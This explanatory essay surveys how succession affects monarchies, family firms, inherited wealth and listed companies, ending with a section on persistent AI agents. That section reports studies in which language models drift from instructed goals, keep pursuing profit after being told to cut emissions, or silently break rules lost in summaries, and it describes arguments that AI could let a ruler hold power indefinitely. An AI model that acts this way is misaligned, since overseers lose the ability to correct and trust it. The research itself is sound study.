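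Among unconstrained rulers, an increase of one standard deviation in ability added about 14 per cent to the state's land and 16 per cent to its urban population. Among constrained rulers, the estimated effects were slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero. England moved from the first pattern to the second. Before 1600 its results depended on the monarch's ability about as much as they did in France and Spain, and after 1600 the connection disappeared. The connection was strongest in Prussia, where few institutions limited the monarch, according to NBER's *Do Leaders Matter?*, a summary of an earlier version of the study.

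Only about 5 per cent of the reigns, fewer than 20, count as constrained, which is a small sample for such a conclusion. But Ottinger and Voigtländer got the same result from a different measure, the share of years in a century when parliament met. Where it met in half of all years, as it did in roughly the top quarter of reigns, the ruler's ability made almost no difference. This measure is crude because it gives one figure for a whole century, but it covers far more cases.

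A parliament that limits the harm a king like Carlos II can do also limits the good a king like Carlos III can do. It is unclear whether this trade-off was worthwhile on average. Urban population grew faster under constrained rulers according to the first measure, but the second indicates the opposite. Ottinger and Voigtländer suggest that strong parliaments may have protected north-western Europe from its monarchs just as royal families were becoming more inbred.

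### Hereditary rule as a substitute for constraints

Although unconstrained heirs can do great harm, evidence from more recent times suggests that a country without a parliament is better off with hereditary rulers. Besley and Reynal-Querol (2017), in *The Logic of Hereditary Rule*, collected data on leaders in 197 countries between 1874 and 2004. They count a leader as hereditary if a parent or grandparent had also been head of state, which was true of 6.4 per cent. They count constraints on a leader's power as strong only where a country has the top score of 7.

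Where constraints on leaders were weak, economies grew by an average of 0.89 per cent a year under non-hereditary leaders and about 2 per cent under hereditary ones. Over 30 years, an economy grows by about 30 per cent at the first rate and about 80 per cent at the second. Where constraints were strong, growth was also about 2 per cent a year, with no clear difference between the two kinds of leader.

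Hereditary leaders were less likely to have a college degree, so better education does not explain their results. On average, they took office at 42 and stayed for 11.5 years, while other leaders took office at 53 and stayed for 5. The economist Mancur Olson argued that a king's wish to leave an inheritance also makes him plan further ahead.

In Besley and Reynal-Querol's own model, a ruler's wish for his child to succeed him can motivate good policy, but only if the succession depends on it. Suppose good policy takes a ruler 3 units of effort, and seeing his child succeed him is worth 10. If the people who decide the succession, such as generals or aristocrats, will accept the child only after good policy, the ruler makes the effort. If they care only whether the child is popular, he does not. Either arrangement can last, because each side is responding sensibly to what it expects of the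 other. If there are strong constraints on the ruler's power, he has to adopt good policy anyway, so the dynasty adds nothing. A persistent AI agent would have no successor for anyone to refuse, so this pressure would not work on it.

Besley and Reynal-Querol also found that hereditary rule was more likely to end when growth was poor, as the model predicts. This creates a survivorship problem, because the hereditary leaders who remain in the data come disproportionately from countries that were doing well. The difference in growth remains after a range of statistical adjustments, but the study has no equivalent of inbreeding to separate the effect of hereditary rule from the effect of a country's circumstances.

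These results do not contradict the evidence on firms, because the alternative to an heir differs between firms and countries. A family firm can replace an heir with a hired manager whom the board can dismiss. In a country with weak constraints on the ruler, the alternative may be a general who has seized power and does not know how long he will keep it.

### An heir whom nobody has to choose

Hereditary rule can also make the transfer of power safer. OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) describes the deaths of European monarchs as moments of insecurity that often led to civil or international war. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, explain why a ruler who shares power with nobles or generals is in danger whether or not he names a successor. If he doesn't name one, his supporters have little reason to stay loyal as he ages, because nobody can promise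 to reward them after his death. Kokkonen and Sundell call this the coordination problem. If he does name one, he creates a rival who gains from his death, which they call the crown-prince problem.

Around the year 1000, European states used three main rules to decide who would be the next ruler. In some, the elite elected a king, usually from the royal family. In others, mostly Slavic states, the throne passed to the king's eldest brother before any of his sons. Under primogeniture, then confined to a few Iberian states, it passed to the eldest son. The first two rules tended to produce adult rulers who could lead an army, which mattered when a foreign invasion could destroy the whole elite.

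An eldest son is a safer heir than a brother because he is younger. If a king is 50, a brother of 48 who waits for him to die naturally may get only a few years on the throne, or none, while a son of 20 can expect decades. The elite also know who will succeed the king, and can expect the new ruler to reign long enough to reward them.

Kokkonen and Sundell studied 961 monarchs in 42 states between 1000 and 1800. Rivals and rebels deposed fewer monarchs in states that practised primogeniture than in other states, and a similar pattern holds in the few absolute monarchies that remain today. By 1801, every surviving European monarchy had adopted primogeniture. Others, such as Poland, had fallen to foreign enemies. Kokkonen and Sundell call the link between primogeniture and strong states tentative. Kings who were already secure may also have found it easier to impose a rule that favoured their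 own sons.

Later work by the same researchers partly addresses this problem by using natural deaths, whose timing does not depend on politics. Opalo (2020), in *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*, quotes their summary, which covers 28 states over 800 years. A monarch's death substantially raised the risk of civil war, but less under primogeniture, and wars of succession became much rarer once hereditary monarchies replaced elective ones. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* adds that under primogeniture, rulers stayed in power longer and dynasties lasted longer.

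Relatives other than the heir also helped monarchs stay in power. Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Blood Is Thicker than Water*, found that monarchs with larger families were less likely to lose the throne to challengers from the elite. Wang (2018), in *Sons and Lovers*, compares more than 1,000 monarchs in China and Europe, disputes the view that Europe's rulers were unusually secure, and stresses that marriage and inheritance customs affected how long rulers survived.

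### The price of an orderly hand-off

Primogeniture prevents fights over who should rule because it selects the heir by birth order, regardless of ability. Rousseau thought that people had knowingly accepted the risk of a child or a fool on the throne to avoid such quarrels. Regents governed in about a fifth of the reigns that Ottinger and Voigtländer studied, mostly because the heir was too young.

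Suppose, using invented figures, that choosing the ablest son would add 10 per cent to a state's wealth over his reign, but that letting the brothers compete for the throne carries a one-in-four chance of a civil war that destroys 40 per cent of it. The expected loss from war is also 10 per cent, so open competition and automatic succession by the eldest son are equally good. If the risk of war is higher, the country should accept the eldest son, even if everyone knows that his brother is abler.

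If a strong parliament limits rulers so much that their ability makes almost no difference, the country loses very little by fixing the heir in advance. A family firm that always appoints the eldest son gives up ability in return for much less, because brothers who quarrel over a furniture company may end up in court but don't start a civil war. Monarchies may therefore have had good reason to adopt primogeniture, the rule that Bloom and Van Reenen found among the worst-managed family firms.

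The two arguments for hereditary rule also conflict. In Besley and Reynal-Querol's model, the ruler governs well because others may refuse to let his child succeed him. Under strict primogeniture nobody is supposed to refuse, so the ruler loses that reason to govern well, though he may still care what his son inherits. A country that keeps the right to reject a bad king's son preserves the incentive but restores some of the uncertainty that leads to war.

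Primogeniture also requires a living heir. Carlos II of Spain died childless, and the struggle that followed brought a new dynasty to the throne. Ottinger and Voigtländer found weak evidence that more inbred monarchs had fewer children, so the marriages that kept a crown within the family may also have made an orderly succession less likely.

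## What repeated hand-offs do to wealth and power

Primogeniture passed a crown undivided to one heir. A business family usually has to divide its fortune among several children and pay tax on it, and about 30 years later the children do the same. Even a modest loss at each hand-off might eventually ruin the family, as in the saying that wealth lasts only three generations. Whether that happens depends on how fast the fortune grows between hand-offs and how long each loss lasts.

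### One-off losses and lasting ones

Converting a loss that comes once in a generation to a yearly rate makes it comparable with yearly growth. If a family loses a share L of its wealth every T years, the equivalent yearly rate of loss is −ln(1 − L)/T, where ln is the natural logarithm. A family that loses half its wealth every 30 years loses the equivalent of about 2.3 per cent a year (0.693/30).

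A healthy business can grow enough to make up for the loss at each hand-off. At 5 per cent a year, a fortune is 4.3 times as large after 30 years. If the family then loses half, it still has 2.2 times what it started with. The table follows a $10 million fortune growing at that rate until just after the third hand-off, 90 years later.

| Share lost at each hand-off (per cent) | Equivalent yearly drag (per cent) | Fortune after 90 years ($ million) |
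|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 807 |
| 20 | 0.7 | 413 |
| 50 | 2.3 | 101 |
| 80 | 5.4 | 6 |

At this growth rate, the family would have to lose 77 per cent at every hand-off before its fortune stopped growing.

A lasting fall in returns is often worse than a one-off loss. Over 30 years, money that earns 10 per cent a year grows to 17.4 times its starting value, and money that earns 6 per cent grows to 5.7 times, about a third as much. An heir who permanently lowers the return from 10 to 6 per cent therefore costs the family about as much over 30 years as one who loses two-thirds of the fortune at the start and earns 10 per cent on the rest.

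These illustrative figures assume that the owners reinvest all profit, which few families do. Spending can matter as much as the quality of the heirs. If the family with the 5 per cent return spends 3 per cent of its wealth each year, the fortune grows only 1.8-fold between hand-offs, and losing half at each hand-off leaves each generation about a tenth poorer than the last.

Simple comparisons suggest that firms earn one to two percentage points less under heirs than under hired managers. If a firm earns 8 per cent instead of 10 for 30 years, its owners end up with 58 per cent of what they would have had. If the shortfall lasts only three years, they lose about 5 per cent. Most researchers followed firms for only three to five years after the hand-off, so they could not distinguish a bad start from a permanent decline. Returns probably don't fall by several points at every hand-off, because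 the discount for descendants among Fortune 500 firms does not grow from one generation to the next, although some of the decline may be hidden because failed firms drop out of the sample.

### Division among heirs

Some losses would occur even if every child were as able as the founder. If a founder leaves equal shares to two children, each has half the fortune. That is a loss of 2.3 per cent a year for each branch of the family, though the family as a whole loses nothing. Marriage can make up a branch's loss. A daughter who inherits half a fortune and marries a man with half of a similar one starts a household as rich as her parents'.

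Division can also shrink the firm by making it harder to raise money. In many countries, the law requires business owners to leave a minimum share of their estate to heirs who will not run the company. Ellul, Pagano and Panunzi argue in *Inheritance Law and Investment in Family Firms* (2010) that this reduces the future income the firm can promise to outside investors.

Suppose a project will earn 100 after the founder's daughter takes over. She has to keep at least 40, because with a smaller share she would gain more by draining money from the firm than by running it well. That leaves up to 60 for outside investors. If inheritance law entitles her brother to 20, only 40 is left for them, and the family has to abandon a project that needs 50 from outside. The founder could avoid the problem by leaving the brother a house or savings instead, so the law should matter most where the firm makes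 up nearly all of the family's wealth.

Ellul and colleagues tested this on 10,004 firms in 38 countries between 1990 and 2006. Family firms invested less in countries with stricter inheritance laws, while other firms invested about as much as they did elsewhere. Strict inheritance laws may go together with other conditions that discourage investment, such as weak courts, but weak courts should have held back the other firms too. The comparison could still be misleading if some condition other than inheritance law harms only family firms.

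### Tax on the hand-off

In 2002, Greece cut its tax on passing a business to a relative from 20 per cent to about 2 per cent. An heir usually cannot sell a fifth of a workshop to pay a tax bill, so the money often has to come out of the business. For a firm worth €1 million that earns €80,000 a year, the old rate takes two and a half years' profit and the new rate takes about three months'.

In *The Effect of Succession Taxes on Family Firm Investment*, Tsoutsoura (2015) used the reform to measure the effect of the tax. She collected data on every transfer of a Greek limited-liability company between 1999 and 2005, according to Chicago Booth's *Succession Taxes Are Costly for Family Firms*. The higher tax reduced investment by more than 40 per cent around family successions, slowed sales growth and reduced the firms' cash. It also strongly affected whether families kept or sold their firms.

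In a working paper on the same reform, Tsoutsoura (2011) used two methods. The first adds a further comparison to difference-in-differences, which should cancel out general changes in the Greek economy around 2002. The second uses the sex of the departing owner's first-born child as an instrumental variable, as in the Danish research, and has the same weakness if families prepare sons for the job years ahead. She found the same kind of harm with both methods. Her estimates cover the years around the hand-off, so the long-run cost depends on whether firms later make the investments they put off.

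By the earlier formula, a tax of 20 per cent every 30 years takes about 0.7 per cent of a fortune a year, and a tax of 2 per cent takes less than 0.1 per cent. Even the higher rate would not by itself stop a growing fortune. It would do more harm if it forced a small firm to go without new machinery for several years. Many inherited firms are small. Chicago Booth reports that 690,000 family firms with 2.8 million employees change hands every year in the European Union, an average of about four employees each.

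*Should Continued Family Firms Face Lower Taxes Than Other Estates?* models heirs who decide whether to keep or close the family business. Winding up a firm wastes money, which is a reason to give tax relief to heirs who continue. But relief can also persuade heirs of low ability to stay in charge, which keeps better entrepreneurs out. If the heirs who sell because of the tax are the least able, their families may end up richer without the firm.

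### Where the survival figures come from

Consultants and journalists often support the three-generation saying with the claim that 30 per cent of family businesses reach the second generation, 13 per cent the third and 3 per cent the fourth. These figures come from a 1987 study by John Ward, an American specialist in family business. According to Oregon State University's *Second look*, Ward and his colleagues used historical business records to follow 200 Illinois manufacturers from 1924 to 1984.

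Family Business Magazine's *A critical look at 'survival' statistics* reports that 20 per cent of the firms were still independent and operating under the same name in 1984. Of the other 80 per cent, 33 per cent had ended within 30 years of their founding, 35 per cent after 30 to 60 years, 16 per cent after 60 to 90 years, and 16 per cent after more than 90 years.

The popular version misstates these results. Ward counted 30 years as a generation, so a firm that lasted 60 years had survived *through* the second generation. Quoting this as survival *to* the second generation makes firms appear to die a generation too early. Family Business Consulting Group, which Ward co-founded, pointed out the mistake in 1999, yet it also appears in the description of his book *Keeping the Family Business Healthy* on his own university's website. According to Oregon State University, the 3 per cent figure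 originally referred to firms that prospered. The Family Business Institute, which the press often credits with the numbers, says they are not its own.

The 30 per cent may also be too low. It seems to come from adding the two groups of 16 per cent, but those are percentages of the firms that had ended. The firms still going in 1984 had also lasted at least 60 years, since they all existed by 1924. Counting them, about 46 per cent of the 200 firms survived through the second generation (20 per cent plus 32 per cent of the other 80 per cent). The opening of *The Challenge of Keeping a Family Firm Alive* (Ward 2011) agrees with this. It puts the share at less than two-thirds, and the share that last through the third generation at 13 per cent. But Ward's consulting firm stands by the 30 per cent, so the published summary or one of Ward's sentences may contain an error.

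Even a correct percentage would show little about whether families lose their wealth. Ward's study treated a firm as gone if its owners sold it or merged it with another company, however good the price. According to *Family Business Magazine*, a later study by Zellweger, Nason and Nordqvist found that 118 business families controlled 3.4 companies on average and had controlled 6.1 over their history. By Ward's standard, the average family had failed 2.7 times. INSEAD Knowledge reports that close to 90 per cent of these families were involved in more than one business. All of them were still in business when the researchers found them, so the study does not show how often families lose everything.

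The figures also lack a comparison group, and one set of manufacturers that lived through the Great Depression may not represent other firms. *Crossroads of Family Business Research and Firm Demography* (2011) traces the survival rate to its source and recommends studying survival with the methods researchers use for firms in general. Another common claim, about why most family successions fail, rests on a study of 2,500 families by the advisers Roy Williams and Vic Preisser. Oregon State University points out that they disclosed too little about their methods for others to check the result.

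### Florentine families over six centuries

The saying is about wealth, so tax records allow a more direct test of it than company records. In 1427 Florence, short of money, surveyed the property and occupations of about 10,000 families. *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run* (Barone and Mocetti, 2021) estimates the earnings and property of the families with each surname in 1427, then tests whether these predict the earnings and property of people with the same surname in the city's 2011 tax records. The study matched about 800 surnames, covering 52,000 taxpayers in 2011.

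The result is an elasticity, the percentage difference between descendants associated with a 1 per cent difference between their ancestors. For earnings it is about 0.04, so if one family earned 10 per cent more than another in 1427, its descendants would earn about 0.4 per cent more now. Descendants of a family at the 90th percentile of the 1427 distribution earn about 5 per cent more than descendants of one at the 10th percentile, and own about 12 per cent more property.

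Twelve per cent is a small remnant of a Renaissance fortune, but it is surprising that any remains. Barone and Mocetti estimate the elasticity between parents and children in modern Florence at 0.46. At that rate, a man who earns ten times the average would typically have children who earn 2.9 times the average and grandchildren who earn 1.6 times the average. Most of the advantage is gone by the third generation, as the saying suggests, though the grandchildren are still well off. After 20 generations at that rate, the elasticity would be less than one-millionth. For the elasticity between 1427 and 2011 to be 0.04, each generation would have had to pass on about 85 per cent of its advantage.

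Barone and Mocetti offer two explanations. Florence was much less mobile in the fifteenth century than it is now, and ancestors further back than parents may affect people's prospects directly. They also found that people are slightly more likely to be lawyers, bankers or goldsmiths today if more of their presumed ancestors were. A surviving family advantage therefore need not consist of the original money. The descendants of families that were rich in 1427 also seem to have a "glass floor", with relatively few in the bottom third today.

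A shared surname does not prove descent, since an unrelated Franceschi could have moved to Florence in 1950. Barone and Mocetti reassigned surnames at random a million times, and fewer than 1 per cent of attempts gave a link as strong as the real one. False matches would usually make persistence look weaker than it is. Families that left Florence or died out are a bigger problem. Assuming their descendants kept no advantage lowers the elasticity to about 0.016 for earnings and 0.010 for wealth. Both are still positive, though the earnings figure is only weakly significant.

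Advisers to rich families have overstated this study's findings. Across all the surnames it covers, most of the advantage disappeared, though more slowly than economists expected. Yet BanyanGlobal's *Do Most Family Businesses Really Fail By the Third Generation?* tells owners not to worry that their wealth will evaporate. It cites the finding that today's top earners in Florence were already near the top six centuries ago, but that finding concerns only five surnames.

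### Slaveholders' descendants after the Civil War

Some families have recovered after losing most of their fortune at once. The abolition of slavery after the American Civil War destroyed the wealth that white Southerners held in enslaved people. *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021) compares white households that were equally rich in 1860 but held different numbers of slaves. By 1870, those with more slaves had lost substantially more wealth. Their sons had almost entirely caught up with the sons of the other households by 1900, and their grandsons had fully caught up by 1940. In an earlier version of the paper, the grandsons had more education and better occupations than their counterparts.

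Some of this recovery would have happened anyway. If children keep about half of any gap between their parents, only a quarter of it remains among the grandchildren, without any special effort. The sons of former slaveholders recovered faster than that by 1900, so something seems to have helped them. Ager and colleagues found that marriages and other ties to elite families may have done so, and that inherited skill and business talent seem to have mattered less. The earlier version of their paper reports that the sons married into other former slaveholding families.

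A family that divides its land among five sons can still give all five the same connections. These connections also survive a confiscation or a bankruptcy, at least while the other families in the network remain rich. An heir who manages the firm badly may therefore leave his children less money but nearly the same place in society.

### Political families that last

Elected heirs can keep office despite poor results, yet many political families still disappear. In *Networks of Power*, Verma (2021) studied why some families last in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state. He traced the family ties of about 20,000 winners and runners-up in elections between 1974 and 2019, and did fieldwork in four districts.

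Families from dominant castes and families that started with more wealth were more likely to succeed. Families that spread their wealth over several kinds of business and their relatives over several offices lasted longer. One member might sit in the state assembly while another runs a local council and a third owns schools. If the first loses his seat, the family still has money and influence with officials until the next election. Verma describes some of these families as operating like a cartel, with links to bureaucrats, contractors and brokers. He considers access to such networks necessary for this strategy, but not sufficient for a family to last.

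Suppose a family has a 30 per cent chance of losing each office it holds at an election. If it holds three and the results are independent, its chance of losing them all is 2.7 per cent. The results are rarely independent, because a swing against a party can defeat all the relatives at once. This is one reason for a family to hold businesses as well as seats.

A hand-off can increase a political family's power if the family has enough capable relatives and there are enough offices to win. Three children who enter politics can each hold an office, whereas splitting a firm among them would leave each with a third of it.

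Verma's evidence does not prove that diversification makes families last. A family that has held power for 40 years has had more time to buy schools and place cousins on councils than one that lost after a single term. He found that old families declined when they had not diversified, which fits his theory, but a declining family may have sold its businesses or lost its lesser offices because it was already in trouble.

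### Companies with no natural lifespan

A listed company need never pass to anyone's child, and the law sets no limit on its life. If family succession were the main reason firms disappear, listed companies should last much longer. In *The mortality of companies* (2015), Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues analysed 26,561 companies from a database of firms traded in North America between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in the database and as dead when it stopped reporting them.

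Half of the companies had disappeared after about ten years. Three methods that include companies still alive at the end of the period give estimates of 10.5 to 11.9 years. A fourth gives about 7 years, but it leaves those companies out, which makes lives look too short. The pattern was similar in every sector of the economy.

Daepp and colleagues found that a company's risk of disappearing hardly depended on how long it had been listed. A company listed for 30 years was about as likely to disappear in the next year as one listed for ten. The exception was that companies were less likely to disappear in their first few years on the market, perhaps because they still had the money they had raised. Earlier researchers had proposed reasons why age should matter. Young firms lack experience and customers, so they might die more often. Old firms accumulate rules and stale relationships, or become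 so specialized that a change in the market ruins them, so their risk might rise with time.

A constant average death rate can hide ageing in individual firms. If half of all companies were fragile and half robust, the fragile ones would disappear first, and the average death rate should fall with age as the robust ones made up more of the survivors. If the rate stays level, the risk to each surviving company may be rising. Daepp and colleagues report that companies that were larger at the start lived longer, so companies do differ in this way.

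Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45.1 per cent of the disappearances, and bankruptcy and liquidation for 8 per cent. With a half-life of ten years, about 7 per cent of companies disappear each year, so about 0.6 per cent a year went bankrupt or into liquidation. Another 43 per cent of disappearances were listed as "unlisted" or "other". If all of those were failures too, the rate would be about 3.5 per cent a year. The wealth lost to failure each year could therefore be much smaller or somewhat larger than the 2.3 per cent a year lost when a fortune halves every generation.

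A takeover is often good for a company's owners, because the buyer has to pay them, but it ends the company's independence. An organisation that wants wealth may do well out of one, while an organisation that wants to stay in control has to keep enough votes to refuse every offer. Families often keep that many votes, which may be why family firms seem to last longer. After 60 years, 20 per cent of the Illinois manufacturers were still independent, but fewer than 2 per cent would have been if they had disappeared at the rate of listed companies. BanyanGlobal concludes from a similar comparison that family businesses last far longer than typical public companies. However, Ward's study dated firms from their founding, while Daepp and colleagues dated them from their first appearance in stock-market data. Manufacturers already established in 1924 were also probably hardier than the average newly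 listed company.

In British data, companies die at nearly the same rate as in the North American data. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Corporate Darwinism* (2021) reports that of 1,513 companies followed from 1948, 19 survived for 70 years. If the rate was constant, about 6 per cent of the remaining companies died each year, which gives a half-life of 11 years.

A few organisations have lasted far longer. Kongo Gumi, a Japanese temple builder founded in AD 578, went into liquidation in 2006 after more than 1,400 years. Daepp and colleagues assume a death rate of 10 per cent a year and calculate that a company has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving for a century. If all companies died at that rate, none in the world should reach 200 years. But their own estimate of a ten-year half-life implies a rate of about 7 per cent, which raises the chance of surviving a century to about 1 in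 1,000 and of surviving 200 years to about one in a million. Even at this lower rate, 200-year-old firms should be very rare, so the many old firms in Japan and Europe suggest that some companies face much lower risks than the average listed one.

Listed companies also change chief executives many times, so their death rate does not show what would happen to an organisation whose leader never changed. It does show that avoiding family succession does not protect a company from competitors, takeovers or falling demand for its products.

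## Whether an AI agent that persists would avoid these losses

No person has led an organisation for centuries, so the case for a persistent AI agent is an argument about future technology. Researchers can check parts of it against today's AI agents, in which a language model (a system trained on large amounts of text) works towards a goal through a series of actions, such as searching files or buying shares.

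### The argument that AI could hold power indefinitely

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to build an institution that pursues the same goals for millions of years, though they do not predict that anyone will build one. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, and "lock-in" as an event after which far fewer long-run futures remain likely.

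The institution first has to store its values. Writing preserves only part of what people thought, and nobody can ask the Bible's writers what they would have made of a new weapon. An AI system that had learned the founders' values in detail could answer such questions. Computers can also store the system almost without error. Suppose each stored digit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of damage. If the institution keeps three copies and uses the majority value, the chance of a wrong digit falls to about 3 in a million, and with five copies to about 1 in 100 million. This assumes that the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep them far enough apart that one earthquake could not destroy them all.

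The institution also needs something to act on its stored values. Today's rulers rely on officials and soldiers who have aims of their own. Finnveden and colleagues think that, with enough time and effort, developers could build AI systems that share the institution's goals to do this work. A system might still change its goals as it learned about the world. To guard against this, the institution could have a fresh copy of the original system judge each difficult decision, reset working systems to a tested state, and put important questions to a vote among several copies.

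Finally, the institution has to survive. The argument assumes that it already has uncontested military and economic power, so it could spread spare copies of everything it needs across the world and watch other groups closely enough to stop them from building a rival.

Finnveden and colleagues find the arguments about storage and survival solid. They are less sure that the systems would keep their goals, because they cannot rule out every source of change. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since an institution willing to give up all progress would have little to learn and therefore little reason to change.

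In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that such stability would be new, because death has naturally limited how long any set of values can hold power. People who want to control the future die, cannot fully determine the next generation's values, and cannot set up institutions that will reliably follow their wishes. He imagines Stalin in the 1950s training an AI system to imitate his personality. Copies of it could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army, and would not have aged. Such a ruler would need no heir and would not depend on subordinates who might refuse an order.

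### Copying without regression to the mean

In the earlier example, a founder whose ability is 3 standard deviations above average has a child with an expected ability of +1.2. If each generation resembled the last to the same degree, the grandchild's would be about +0.5. An AI agent's ability lies mainly in its weights, the numbers its model acquired in training, which a computer can copy exactly. A copy of an agent at +3 therefore also starts at +3, as does a copy of that copy. The owners also don't have to compare candidates to succeed the agent, so they can't misjudge them.

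Copying an AI agent exactly preserves its skill but not its luck. If a company keeps whichever of its agents earned the most last year, that agent's results will probably fall, just as the lucky founders' results would have in the first section's example.

Identical weights don't guarantee identical behaviour either, because a model's output also depends on the text it receives, including its instructions and a record of what it has done so far. Two copies that have worked for a year in different offices will have different records. Whether an agent keeps its original advantage then depends on how much of its record it can keep and how that record affects its goals.

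### Whether goals hold under pressure

An agent that kept its goals would never pass control to an heir who cared less about the firm. Goal drift is the gradual departure of an agent's behaviour from the goal it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested for it by having four language models from 2024 manage a portfolio at an invented investment firm. The instructions set a goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. During 30 simulated quarters, the model received news and emails that favoured the opposite goal, though none told it to change its goal. For example, a model instructed to cut emissions might read that competitors were earning more, or hear from a pension fund that was short of money.

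The drift score compares each model's investments under pressure with those it made without pressure. If a model spends 80 per cent of its budget on suitable shares without pressure and 60 per cent with it, the score is 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, every model drifted. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Drift nearly disappeared when the instructions added that the stated goal was the model's only goal.

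In a harder test, the models had instructions to pursue profit first, then return to their main goal of cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to that goal almost perfectly even after 64 quarters of pursuing profit. OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16. The models failed to sell old shares more often than they bought the wrong new ones.

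Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. One possibility was that the original instructions have less effect once a lot of text follows them. But when they filled the first phase with a single repeated token (a word or part of a word), most models drifted far less than before, so length alone did not explain the drift. When they replaced the model's past actions with meaningless strings, drift rose with the number of strings, which suggests that models copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, so Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

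Newer models do better in the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with seven model versions from 2025 and found almost no drift over 30 quarters. They then had these models take over a portfolio from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted, and gave them the record of its actions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted further. Versions that reason at length before acting resisted better, but some identified the right goal and did not fully pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across all the takeover tests. In the longest of these, most models put new money into the right shares but kept the wrong ones they had inherited.

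A model's own history can have the same effect. In another test, a model pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers changed its instructions to tell it to cut emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit.

These results pose a problem for an agent that persists by continuing to run. The agent that kept its history did not follow its instructions, because that history acted as a precedent. A fresh copy given only the instructions probably would have followed them. An agent may therefore keep its goals better if it often restarts from its original state, which is close to a hand-off between identical leaders.

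The takeover results depend on the setting. When the models had to rank patients in a simulated emergency room, most of them recovered the right goal after taking over from GPT-4o mini. These experiments all lasted dozens of steps, used goals from written instructions, and put two goals in open conflict. They provide little evidence about whether an agent would hold a goal for decades, or whether the results apply to goals acquired in training.

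Longer tests would also need a way to tell drift from sensible adjustment. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), researchers have proposed several measures, but none is yet standard. A commander wants an agent to change its priorities when new intelligence arrives, but not to start following a mistaken reading of its orders, and both look like a departure from the original plan.

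### What an agent loses between sessions

The weights of a present-day model usually stay fixed while it works, so what an agent learns during that time exists only as text. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and it often becomes less accurate well before it reaches that limit. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the model summarizes its record and continues from the summary. According to *Slipstream* (2026), compaction is a routine part of long tasks, and systems often start it well before the window is full.

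*KVMem* (2026) argues that an incomplete summary is guaranteed to keep what matters only if its writer knows in advance what will matter. Suppose one customer has always paid on time and another has paid late twice, both times in winter. If the agent summarises both histories as "pays reliably", it can no longer tell the two customers apart when a cold winter comes.

Zahn and Chana measured the loss in *Facts as First-Class Objects* (2026). They asked a Claude model to reduce 2,000 facts about drugs to about a thirty-seventh of their length. The model could then answer 40 per cent of questions about the facts, and replied to the rest that it did not have the answer. In another test, they put 20 unusual rules for a software project, such as storing data only in the European Union, into a long conversation and summarised it repeatedly. On average, 91 per cent of the rules survived one round,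 62 per cent two and 46 per cent three. This time the model gave no sign that any were missing, and it confidently broke the lost rules. An agent can therefore drift from its goals just because its summaries drop them. Zahn and Chana were promoting their own memory system and chose how severely to shorten the text, so other systems may lose less.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) is the closest test of hand-offs between AI agents. It used 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one game, the player sees dials, buttons and lamps, and must work out that a button works only if the dials match what two of the lamps show. A test model reached the goal in 0.6 per cent of attempts without the rules, and in 96 per cent when given a statement of them in at most 300 characters.

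Liu compared a single agent that played a game eight times and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that played once each. Each agent in the chain received only a 300-character note from the one before it. The starting position changed every time, so only the rules were worth passing on. The table gives average scores out of 5 for the last four rounds. The last column is the gap between the single agent's score and the chain's, divided by the single agent's gain over an agent with no information.

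| Model | No information | Chain of eight agents | One agent with full memory | Learning lost in the chain (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 19 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 48 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (31 games) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 39 |

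For most models, a chain of eight agents ended up where the single agent had been after about four rounds.

To find the cause, Liu ran further versions on the ten games where each of three models had lost the most. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 4.24 as a single agent and 1.65 as a chain. It scored 4.29 when a new agent took over each round with the complete record of earlier rounds. Changing the agent therefore did not lower the score, which is the best experimental evidence that a copy with the original's full record is as good as the original. The score was 3.47 when each agent received a 300-character note written from the complete record, so most of the loss in the ordinary chain came from writing each summary from the previous one.

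Choosing the games with the largest losses probably exaggerates the benefit of a better note, because part of a large loss is bad luck that would not recur. Across all 56 games, letting the writer read the full record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points that GPT-6.1 Sol had lost, or about 60 per cent, compared with 70 per cent in the games with the largest losses.

The chain lost almost nothing in games that the single agent solved within two rounds, but about one point in games that the single agent took more than four rounds to solve or never solved. Liu's explanation is that notes hold only conclusions, so when a rule takes several rounds to discover, the observations that would have revealed it are lost at each hand-off and no agent in the chain sees enough to state it. Telling agents to record evidence or list open questions hardly helped. Founders' tacit knowledge may be lost in a similar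 way, since a successor who learns the founder's rules does not inherit the cases from which she could have worked out new ones.

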